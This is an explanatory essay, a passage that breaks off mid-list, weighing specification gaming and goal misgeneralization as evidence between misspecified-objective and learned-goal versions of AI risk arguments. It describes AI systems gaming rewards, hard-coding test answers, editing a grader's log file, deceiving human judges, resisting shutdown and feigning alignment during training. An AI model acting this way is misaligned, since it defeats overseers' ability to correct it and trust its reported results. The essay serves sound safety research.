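# Goal misgeneralization and specification gaming as tests between two versions of the AI risk argument

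## Two versions of the argument and two ways training goes wrong

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are two ways an AI system can become good at something its designers did not want. In specification gaming, the designers state an objective that leaves out or distorts part of what they want, and the system scores well on the stated objective while failing the intended one. In goal misgeneralization, the designers give correct feedback throughout training, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward and pursues that goal once circumstances change. Researchers have demonstrated both, mostly in games and small simulated worlds, and writers on AI risk cite the demonstrations as early evidence about far more powerful systems.

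Such evidence could bear on at least two versions of the AI risk argument. In the misspecified-objective version, a powerful system maximizes an objective that its designers stated wrongly. In the learned-goal version, an agent comes out of training with goals of its own, which may differ from the objective its designers stated. Both versions end with a capable system working against people, but they differ on where its goal comes from.

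### Training by reward

Most of the demonstrations come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by having it act and scoring what it does. An agent acts in an environment, such as a maze. Its policy is the rule that selects an action based on what the agent observes. In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The reward function assigns the score, for example 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. Over many rounds, the training algorithm runs the policy and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, until the agent goes to the door.

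The reward function is part of the training process. The finished policy keeps turning observations into actions after the scoring stops, and nothing in the method guarantees that the policy contains a copy of the reward function. Training also covers only a limited range of situations, so researchers test the agent in new ones. A change between the situations an agent trained on and those it now meets is called a distribution shift. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes an imaginary case in which every door in the training mazes is red, while the test mazes have blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Redness is then a proxy, a feature that accompanied reward in training but may not do so later. An agent that learned to go to doors and an agent that learned to go to red things would earn the same reward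 until the test.

### A badly stated objective

The misspecified-objective version is the older of the two, and it takes its picture of an agent from economics. It begins with the premise that a sufficiently capable system will behave as a maximizer. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on that paper, Omohundro (2009) explained why. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy only to end up where they started. He appealed to the expected utility theorem, under which an agent avoids such losses only if it acts as though it maximized the expected value of some utility function. Competitors and natural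 selection remove only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, but a system able to examine and rewrite its own code would have a reason to remove them all. Omohundro thought the same pressures apply whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

The next premise is that the designers supply the goal and are likely to state it badly. Omohundro imagined a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is the number in the register, the robot can raise the number directly without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid this particular problem by defining utility over what happens in the world. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, argued that the difficulty is in writing the definition. No programming language has a term for happiness, so a programmer who wants an AI to promote it must ultimately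 define it in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Paraphrasing it in other high-level words only postpones that work.

A very intelligent system might notice the mistake and still not correct for it. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which serves whatever goal the system has. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on failure modes in Bostrom's book, describes an AI that has the goal of making people smile and achieves it by intervening on their facial muscles. The AI may understand that its programmers meant happiness, but this gives it no reason to stop, because its goal is to make people smile.

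On this account, a mistake becomes a catastrophe because of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. These include staying in operation and keeping one's present goals unchanged, and Omohundro added acquiring space, energy and matter. A chess robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so by its own utility function it should prevent anyone from switching it off. Stuart Russell made the same point in 2019 with the line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) quote in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore resist correction, and if it is more capable than its designers, they may not get a second attempt.

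All this assumes that the agent's goal is the one its designers stated, an assumption the older texts treat rather lightly. Bostrom wrote in his 2012 paper that if designers can engineer a system to stably pursue the goal they set, then we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. He added in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might not be easy in practice. Omohundro allowed that early systems might hold their goals implicitly, somewhere in an algorithm, and expected them to clarify those goals later. The misspecified-objective version assumes that the system does pursue the goal its designers stated, and puts the error in how they stated it.

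### A goal that comes out of training

The learned-goal version starts from the premise that designers of a machine-learning system do not set its goal. They choose what Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected reward, and an algorithm that searches through possible parameters for a model that does well on it. A model can do well on the base objective without having any goal. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a human designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap does no searching itself. Plants similarly carry out routines that natural selection has tuned.

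Sometimes, however, the search may find a model that itself searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a learned model a mesa-optimizer and its inner objective the mesa-objective. The definition concerns the algorithm the model runs, so good results alone do not make a model a mesa-optimizer.

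Why would training produce one? Simple rules suffice for tic-tac-toe, but the best chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of had a hand-coded search built in, and a network that played as well without it would plausibly have to learn something similar. They support the general claim with a small model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy, and the training algorithm has a budget P of optimization, measured by how many times it can halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend f(x) of the budget on finding a model that performs x units of optimization for itself in every situation. It must spread what remains over all N situations in the form of ready-made rules. Each situation then receives

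(P − f(x)) / N + x

units in total, and the argument assumes that training favours the x that makes this sum largest. As N grows, each situation's share of ready-made rules shrinks, while the x units that the model supplies on the spot do not. Varied environments should therefore favour models that search. A preference for compact models pushes the same way, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than every turn of one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and that how hard it is for training to reach a mesa-optimizer step by step is a separate matter.

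The central premise of the learned-goal version is about what training can see. In symbols, with θ for the parameters and π for a policy, Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two objectives as

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The training algorithm selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective, while the model selects the policy that scores best on its own mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the outcome of training only through the behaviour it produces, so training cannot select between two objectives that lead to the same behaviour. For example, if pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights it, and the reward depends only on the lamp, then a model that maximizes light and a model that maximizes button presses will both press the button as often as they can.

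That shows only that a wrong goal is possible. Hubinger and colleagues give further reasons to think one is likely. Many objectives may fit the training data, and most of them differ from the base objective outside it. A proxy can also be simpler to represent and take less computation to pursue. They illustrate this with human evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. To see why stubbing a toe is bad, a child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that it slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. They say the evolution analogy would not hold up under close scrutiny, and they wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

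The problem appears under a distribution shift. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose learned goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. In training, pursuing this goal keeps the floors clean. If the robot later had a way to scatter the dust back, it would do so and sweep again. It would be as skilled as before, but it would use that skill to pursue a goal that no longer matches the reward.

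Ngo and colleagues restate the argument to fit how developers build large language models. A network first learns to predict a large amount of text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it with rewards based on human judgments. They criticize most earlier writing, including Bostrom's and Russell's, for relying on abstract concepts from classical AI and explaining little about how modern systems learn. They define planning towards internally-represented goals more loosely than a mesa-optimizer's explicit search. A policy plans in this sense if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which the network may represent only implicitly. They leave open how far the systems of their day did this, and argue that such planning will become more extensive because it makes good use of limited data.

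Their rule of thumb is that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. An unwanted goal can become correlated with reward in several ways. Human supervisors may reward convincing falsehoods across many tasks, and so reinforce a goal of convincing people. A policy may come to aim at the feedback mechanism, such as the number a supervisor records, even if the reward function is faultless. The correlation may also be an accident of the training tasks. Many tasks require resources, so training might reinforce acquiring them as a goal in its own right.

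From there, Ngo and colleagues' learned-goal version relies on instrumental convergence, as Bostrom's older argument does. They add that a policy with an unwanted long-term goal and enough knowledge of its own situation could behave well throughout training, because high reward protects its goal from modification and makes people more willing to deploy it. They call this deceptive alignment. On their account, a good training record would then be poor evidence of a good goal.

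### Specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and the apparent match

Specification gaming, which many authors call reward hacking, is behaviour that fails the designers' intended objective but scores well on the stated one by exploiting the difference between them. In a 2017 experiment that Ngo and colleagues recount, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to the human judges to be grasping it.

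The standard definition of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). Two settings of a model's parameters can perform equally well on the training data but differ on the test data, and which one training finds depends on the model's biases and on chance. A failure in the test situation counts as goal misgeneralization when the model has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would get the model to do it. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent was trained with rewards for opening boxes in a world where keys were scarce. In a world where it had more keys than it could use, it went on collecting them.

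Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the feedback during training was correct and the agent remains competent. The first condition separates it from specification gaming. The second excludes capability failures, in which an agent gets stuck or moves at random in a new situation. These are usually less harmful because the agent accomplishes nothing in particular. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally, so in that respect it is weaker than what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a mesa-objective.

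Each of the two ways training goes wrong seems to match one version of the argument. Specification gaming looks like a small instance of the misspecified-objective version, because the designers stated the wrong objective and the agent achieved it. Goal misgeneralization looks like a small instance of the learned-goal version, because the agent acquired another goal even though the designers rewarded the right thing. Much of the literature draws similar lines. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, sorts most alignment failures into reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names misspecified goals and misgeneralized goals as the two general ways in which reward maximization may lead to misaligned agents. Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between outer alignment, which concerns the stated objective, and inner alignment, which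 concerns the learned one, suggests the same pairing.

People therefore cite the demonstrations as evidence. A familiar example of specification gaming is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates goal misgeneralization with the CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of a level although its designers had rewarded it only for collecting a coin. Ngo and colleagues, who set out to ground their argument in findings from deep learning, use the claw as an example of misspecified rewards and the surplus keys as an example of misgeneralized goals.

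If each kind of training failure does support its own version of the argument, it also supports a research programme. Someone persuaded by the misspecified-objective version would work on the objective, by scrutinizing reward functions more closely or by learning rewards from human judgments, which Ngo and colleagues credit with avoiding the most obvious errors. A correct objective would remove the danger on that version but not on the learned-goal version, because a mesa-optimizer can behave badly even when the reward function would be safe to optimize. Hubinger and colleagues, who describe this problem, consider changes to other parts of training, including restricting the range of tasks, training on situations chosen to expose bad behaviour, and selecting models partly by their internal workings. In 2019 they judged that the tools for looking inside models were not good enough for the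 more ambitious forms of that selection.

Some improvements could make matters worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates their reward. Better predictions would ordinarily reduce capability failures, but if the reward estimates are systematically wrong, better predictions let the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

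## What each version predicts and when an observation separates them

A demonstration supports one version of the argument over the other only if the result was more probable on that version. Philosophers of statistics call this rule the law of likelihood. Ian Hacking stated it in 1965, and the statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober later took it up. Write P(E | H) for the probability of observing E if hypothesis H is true. Evidence E favours H1 over H2 if P(E | H1) is greater than P(E | H2), and the likelihood ratio

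P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

measures by how much. A ratio of 1 means that E does not separate the two hypotheses.

In the imaginary mazes where every training door is red, an agent could learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both hypotheses make it equally probable that the agent goes to the door in a training maze, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many mazes it solves. A test maze with a blue door and a red object somewhere else can separate them. Suppose an agent that seeks red things would reach the red object in 90% of runs, and an agent that seeks doors would end up there by mistake in 5%. If the agent goes to the red object, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 in favour of the hypothesis that it learned to seek red things.

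Royall proposed treating a ratio of 8 as strong evidence and 32 as very strong, but these are rough guides at best. Hacking himself objected in 1972 that a given ratio does not represent the same amount of evidence in every application (recounted in Vieland 2016, *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*). The ratio also leaves out how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand, so someone who initially thought a hypothesis very unlikely may reasonably still doubt it after a ratio of 18 in its favor.

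Applying the law of likelihood to hypotheses about a neural network's goals raises two further difficulties. First, people have not agreed on how probable each behavior would be if the network had a given goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* allows for this by applying the law to each person's own likelihoods. Second, the law works most cleanly for simple hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to each result. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a critic's essay, notes that defenders often restrict the law to these. "The agent learned to go to red things" is close to being simple, but "the agent learned some goal of its own" is not, because its predictions depend on which goal the agent learned.

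### What a prediction takes for granted

A hypothesis about an agent's goal rarely predicts anything by itself. Similarly, the laws of optics do not give the date of an eclipse until someone adds the positions of the earth, moon and sun. Philosophers call these added claims auxiliary assumptions and associate the problem they create with the physicist Pierre Duhem. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020) state the problem formally in *Duhem's problem revisited*. Suppose a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A together imply that E will not happen, and then E happens. H and A cannot both be true, but we still have to work out how much the result counts against each. For example, an agent that walks past a blue door to a red object may still have the goal of reaching doors but be unable to recognize a blue one.

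Auxiliary assumptions can rescue almost any hypothesis if people choose them after seeing the result. Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, examined one such case. The claim that a designer made living things predicts particular features only with added assumptions about the designer's goals and abilities, and he argued that nobody had independent grounds for those assumptions. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) objects that his restriction on auxiliary assumptions is too strict because it would also rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid.

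Explaining an AI system's behaviour by its goals carries the same risk, since an observer who can attribute any beliefs to the system can fit any goal to any behaviour. But researchers are better placed than proponents of intelligent design because they can often check their assumptions separately. They can read the code to see whether the agent contains its reward function, list the observations it receives, and test whether it can reach a blue door after a little extra training. The predictions below depend mostly on what the agent knows about its reward and how its designers built it.

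### Three readings of "it maximizes the stated objective"

The premise of the misspecified-objective version is that a powerful system maximizes its stated objective. This could mean that the designers built the objective into the system as its goal, that the system learned to aim at reward, or only that training favoured high-scoring behaviour.

A coded-objective agent has the stated reward function as its own goal and plans to maximize it. Omohundro's chess robot was one, and theorists still model agents this way. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a true reward function r* represents the designer's preferences by scoring each outcome between −1 and 1. Because r* is too complex to write down exactly, the agent optimizes an approximation, r̂. The model also assumes that r̂ carries no information about the agent's environment beyond what r* carries. It assumes that the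 agent optimizes r̂ and does not explain how a trained network would come to do so.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise treats the reward function as a program that turns information about the state of the world into a number for the agent to maximize. An agent that cares about the number may have an incentive to rewrite the program, just as Omohundro's robot could raise its register of wins. Until it has access to the program, however, it would behave like an agent that cares about what the program measures.

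A reward-seeker is a trained system that aims at whatever it believes its reward process or grader will score highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, require that the system represent its grader and that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, not just that it score well. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares such a system to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. A reward-seeker need not contain the reward function's code, so it can be wrong about what scores highly. Different reward-seekers may also aim for different parts of the process, such as the sensor readings, the evaluator's judgment or the number stored in a database. These are correlated during training, but Carlsmith expects that aiming for different ones could lead to quite different behaviour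 afterwards.

The weakest reading, called the selection claim here, is only that training selects policies that score highly in training. It does not imply that the resulting system has a goal.

Reward-seeking belongs partly to each version. A reward-seeker gets its goal from training, as the learned-goal version requires, and Ngo and colleagues include aiming at the feedback mechanism among the goals a policy might learn. But it would exploit scoring errors much as a coded-objective agent would. To keep the predictions distinct, "learned goal" from here on means a goal about something other than the reward process, such as doors or red things, and includes the intended goal.

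### Why high scores do not make reward the goal

The selection claim is easy to mistake for one of the stronger readings because people describe reinforcement learning as though the system were working for a prize, like a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits and gets one whenever it sits. Ringer (2022) criticizes this description in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training program uses the scores only to adjust the model's parameters, and the model itself receives nothing. Ringer compares this to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. Eventually the breeder has dogs that sit on command without ever having been given a biscuit.

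Ringer used the distinction to split a common story about deception, in which a model deceives its human judges because it wants their approval. One possibility is that the judges approve of actions they would reject if they knew more, so training makes those actions more common. This explanation requires only the selection claim. Another is that training favours a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the judges' approval, and the model deceives them to achieve that goal.

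A system can learn from text or other evidence that a reward process exists, and designers can give it the reward as one of its observations. Ringer's other conclusion, that a model's learned goal will not be to get more reward because the model never sees the reward, therefore does not follow.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gave a fuller argument that reward probably won't be a trained agent's main goal. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is probably processing trash and cans, so each update strengthens the computations that recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, that doesn't give it a reason to press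 the button, because training has strengthened trash collection and never the pursuit of updates. It may even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so could turn it into a robot that cares about buttons, and then less trash would end up in cans.

Turner argued that selecting agents for high reward need not eventually produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected people for genetic fitness without making them pursue fitness as such. He added that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it, which is also the point of Hubinger and colleagues' lamp and button.

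Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner's example was value iteration, which keeps a table of estimated values for every state and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding states to the states that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, this procedure would eventually produce an agent that travels there to take it. He thought such theorems were irrelevant to real agents because real agents do not explore thoroughly enough to meet the theorems' conditions.

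Turner later specified that his argument was about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning to predict the environment. He accepted that other algorithms might produce reward optimizers, and he had not analysed systems that learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked that such a system could already have thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes an objection that applies even to the methods Turner meant. It is based on meta-learning, in which training produces a network that contains its own learning algorithm.

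A system with a different design could infer that its goal is reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an advanced agent that plans in an unknown environment and has to infer its goal from data. People send it a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, but don't tell it what that was. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion, and it gives the agent an incentive to take control of sending the reward.

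Carlsmith's position seems the most reasonable. He agrees with Turner and Ringer that the structure of training does not settle whether a system will seek reward, so the hypothesis that it will needs support. He still thinks the hypothesis deserves special attention, because aiming at reward produces highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a system that understands it is in training. Designers can also detect and penalize a goal that is easy to separate from reward, such as curiosity, by training in situations where pursuing it scores badly, but this would not remove a goal of getting reward.

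### Predictions in five situations

Suppose the designers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, training has worked, and the agent can reach whatever it aims at. The table gives the predicted behaviour in five situations.

| Situation | Coded-objective agent | Reward-seeker | Selection claim | Learned-goal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a sound reward | Does what the designers intended | Does what the designers intended | Does what the designers intended | Does what the designers intended |
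| Training with a loophole that some runs have found | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploits it |
| Proxy and reward part, and the agent has no information about which one scores | Pursues what the reward function scores | Pursues its best guess, which may be the proxy | No prediction | Pursues one of several proxies or the intended goal |
| Proxy and reward part, and the agent can tell which one scores | Pursues what the reward function scores | Pursues what scores | No prediction | Pursues its learned goal regardless |
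| A loophole that training never rewarded | Exploits it once it discovers that it scores | Exploits it once it believes that it scores | No prediction | Ignores it unless it serves the learned goal |

If the reward is sound, all four hypotheses predict that the agent will go to the door in training. The coded-objective agent calculates that reaching the door gives the highest score, and the reward-seeker goes there because it believes this will increase its score. Under the selection claim, policies that missed the door scored lower, so training made them rare. An agent that learned to go to red things also goes to the door, because every door in training is red.

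The training mazes could also have a loophole. If the reward function adds a point each time the agent crosses the threshold, stepping back and forth earns more than finishing the maze and stopping. The coded-objective agent and the reward-seeker would both step back and forth for the points. The selection claim predicts the same behavior if some run finds the trick by chance, because the updates then make it more common. An agent that learned a goal from this training would do the same, since any goal that made it stop at the door would have scored lower than, for instance, a goal of crossing thresholds. Specification gaming of this kind therefore does not separate the misspecified-objective version from the learned-goal version. A coded-objective agent might discover the loophole by planning, before any run had tried it, but this difference is gone by the end of training.

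The hypotheses predict different behavior when the doors are blue and there are red objects elsewhere. If the agent has no information about which of the two scores, the coded-objective agent still goes to the door, provided that it can recognize one, because its goal is the function that scores doors. The reward-seeker has to guess from experience, and it might guess either, because the thing that scored in every training maze was both a door and red. An agent with a learned goal goes to red objects if it learned to pursue them, and to doors if it learned the intended goal. Going to the red object is therefore strong evidence against the coded-objective hypothesis, but it does little to distinguish a reward-seeker from an agent that has learned to want red things.

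The selection claim concerns only scores in training, so it gives no probability for any of this. A policy that goes to doors and one that goes to red things scored the same in training. Somebody could add an assumption about which policies training tends to find, but the prediction would then come from that assumption. This seriously limits the misspecified-objective version, because the catastrophe it describes happens when a powerful system has options it did not have in training. The truism that training produces high scores is therefore not enough for the argument, which also needs a coded-objective agent or a reward-seeker.

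Researchers can separate a reward-seeker from an agent with a learned goal by giving the agent reliable information, which it can understand, that doors score and red objects do not. A reward-seeker then goes to the door, while an agent that wants red things still goes to the red object. But an agent that learned the intended goal also goes to the door, so the researchers would have to vary what scores, so that in some mazes the red object does. The reward-seeker changes its behaviour to match, while the agent that wants doors does not. A coded-objective agent also keeps going to doors unless the designers change its copy of the reward function too. Højmark and colleagues run this type of test on language models by changing what a model believes its grader prefers.

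Even this test has limits. An agent with a learned goal may pursue reward for a time to protect that goal from modification, as in deceptive alignment. Højmark and colleagues' definition of a reward-seeker deliberately covers both this agent and one that wants reward for its own sake. The label also implies nothing definite about what an agent will do when it believes nobody is scoring it.

A final test adds a lever to the test maze that raises the score by a thousand points, when no training maze had such a lever. A coded-objective agent pulls it once its planning shows that this raises the score, and a reward-seeker pulls it once it believes the same. An agent that wants red things has no reason to pull it unless the lever also gives it access to a red object. Pulling the lever would therefore favour the coded-objective agent and the reward-seeker over a learned goal. Leaving it alone would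 be weaker evidence the other way, because the agent may not have known what the lever did. The lever must also be unlike anything that earned reward in training, because an agent that had often scored by pulling levers might pull this one out of habit, which would show only how far the habit extends.

### A prediction spread over several goals

The learned-goal version makes predictions after a shift, but they are not sharp, because it does not specify which of the goals that fit the training an agent will learn. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post, illustrates this with a small simulated world called Monster Gridworld. The agent scores by collecting apples while five monsters chase it, and a shield lets it survive contact with one monster. The researchers trained it in short runs, in which it needed shields about as much as apples. At least three goals might have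 done similarly well there:

- collect shields and apples;
- collect shields while there are monsters, and otherwise apples;
- collect exactly five shields and then apples.

In a longer test, the agent used up all the monsters and kept collecting shields, which fits the simplest of these goals. The post suggests that training tends to find simpler goals because they fix fewer of the network's parameters, so more of the possible parameter settings produce them. Its two contributors had not tested this guess. A commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more.

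To find how probable a result is on the learned-goal version, one has to average over the goals the agent might have learned. Let L be the learned-goal version and g a goal that fits the training. Then

P(E | L) = Σ P(g | L) × P(E | g),

where the sum runs over all such goals. In the maze, suppose the agent might equally well have learned to go to doors, to red things or to the end of the longest corridor, and that a test maze puts these in three different places. As before, give each agent a 90% chance of reaching its own target and a 5% chance of ending up at each of the other two. The probability that the agent goes to the red object is then

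(0.90 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

The probability of this observation is 0.05 for a coded-objective agent, which aims at the door. The observation therefore favours the learned-goal version by a ratio of about 6.7. The hypothesis that the agent learned specifically to want red things would have had a ratio of 18. The learned-goal version has a lower ratio because it also allowed for goals that the agent turned out not to pursue.

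If the agent goes to the door instead, the probabilities are 0.90 for the coded-objective agent and 0.33 for the learned-goal version, a ratio of only 2.7 in favour of the former. Intended behaviour in a new situation is weak evidence against the learned-goal version because the agent may have learned the intended goal. If a reward-seeker with no information were equally likely to guess that doors, red things or corridor ends earn reward, it would also go to the red object with probability 0.33. The ratio would then be 1, and seeing the agent go to the red object would not separate the reward-seeker from the learned-goal version.

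These figures are invented, and the ratio depends heavily on the equal weights. If we had good reason to think that networks learn colours before shapes, for example, we might give red things a weight of 0.8 and the other two goals 0.1 each. The probability of going to the red object would rise to 0.73, and the ratio against the coded-objective agent to 14.6. But the reason for the weights has to be independent of the result. Otherwise, someone could wait to see where the agent went, put nearly all the weight on the matching goal, and claim a ratio close to 18 whether the agent had gone to the red object or to the end of the corridor.

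## What exploited rewards show

The best-known example of specification gaming comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei first described it in OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

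The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all humans would try to finish the race, or from people's ratings of its runs. It could also train on many racing games and infer what such games usually reward. But they warned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for driving off the road might wrongly infer that leaving the road hardly matters even where the stakes are higher.

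### A collection of exploits

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 cases, including CoastRunners, from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block, so the agent flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, a simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked only because of a bug in the simulator.

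Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns more easily. They note that shaping can change which policy scores best unless it is potential-based. In a potential-based scheme, the designers assign each state s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, moving from s to s′ earns

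Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

A boat that returns to its starting point would then gain no net reward, because the terms cancel over the loop. In CoastRunners, however, the targets gave the boat reward again on every circuit of the lagoon.

They also argue that correct specification may matter more as algorithms improve, since a very good algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. This resembles the misspecified-objective version's claim that a more capable system does more damage with a wrong objective. But the algorithm here is the one that searches for high-scoring policies during training, and a better search can find more exploits whether or not the resulting policies have goals.

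In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna said the collection had over 70 examples. She considered the evidence for specification gaming strong and the evidence for goal misgeneralization weaker. The collection shows that designers working on very different tasks misstate their objectives. It cannot show how often this happens, because it includes only cases where somebody noticed an exploit. It also does not show what the agents were aiming at.

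### Why a reinforced exploit fits every hypothesis

The boat's circling is an exploit that training reinforced because it scored well. As with the maze agent that steps back and forth across a threshold, an agent pursuing the coded objective, a reward-seeker and an agent that had only learned to hit targets would all behave this way. So would a network with no goal that had learned which way to steer at each point in the lagoon. The likelihood ratio between any two of these hypotheses is therefore close to 1.

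The agent's circling is good evidence that it had not learned to finish races. But neither version of the risk argument depended on the agent having learned that, because training had favoured policies that did something else.

The same difficulty arises with more advanced systems. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems aim at, notes that several rival hypotheses about their motives are justified in the same way, because a system with any of these motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, compares three kinds of system. One aims for reward or something close to it. Another aims for long-term power and performs well in training to get it. The third is a kludge, a bundle of separate aims, such as making tests pass and flattering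 the user, each of which happened to be rewarded in training. All three would exploit a flawed reward whenever they could.

CoastRunners and the rest of the collection support a premise of the misspecified-objective version, that people find it hard to state what they want. But the same evidence can also support the learned-goal version, because Ngo and colleagues count a flawed reward among the ways training reinforces an unwanted goal. If researchers became more confident that designers often misstate objectives, they would have more reason to worry under either version, but that wouldn't help them choose between the two.

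### An exploit that training never rewarded

A defender of the misspecified-objective version could reply that an exploit training never rewarded, like the lever in the test maze, would be stronger evidence than the boat's exploit. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that the motives would lead to different behavior in such a case, because a competent reward-seeker has an incentive to find creative new ways of getting reward, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently.

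The reply is right, but novelty comes in degrees. Suppose a language model earned reward for writing programs that pass a set of tests, and in some training runs it passed them by hard-coding, which means writing the expected answers into the program instead of computing them. If the model later meets a new problem with a faulty test and hard-codes the answer, it is reusing a trick from training. A model that had learned to make tests pass would do this as readily as a reward-seeker.

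Now suppose that the grader reads its score from a log file, that the model can edit this file, and that nothing in training resembled this. A model that wants its tests to pass gains nothing by editing the log, whereas a reward-seeker that knows how the grader works gains the full score. If the reward-seeker would edit the log in 80% of runs and the other model in 10%, a single edit would favour reward-seeking by a ratio of 8. (These figures are invented.)

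To use an exploit as evidence, researchers need to know what training rewarded, including any behavior similar to the exploit, and whether the system had reason to believe the exploit would score. They also need to know whether the system understood the task and could have done it properly, and whether its instructions left room for the shortcut. Exploits by language models are harder to interpret because these models have read about many exploits and may repeat one from their training text.

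Few of these facts are public for commercial models. Researchers can address this by controlling the training themselves, as they did with a language model trained to exploit known errors in its reward model, or by changing what a finished model believes about its grader. Developers do not build the reward function into language models as a goal, so the coded-objective hypothesis does not apply to them, and the misspecified-objective version of the argument has to rely on reward-seeking.

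### Exploit rates in reasoning models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often finished language models take a shortcut when one is available. They built eight settings:

- In two coding settings, one with easy problems and one with hard ones, a test expects a wrong output. A model games the setting if its program passes every test, including the faulty one.
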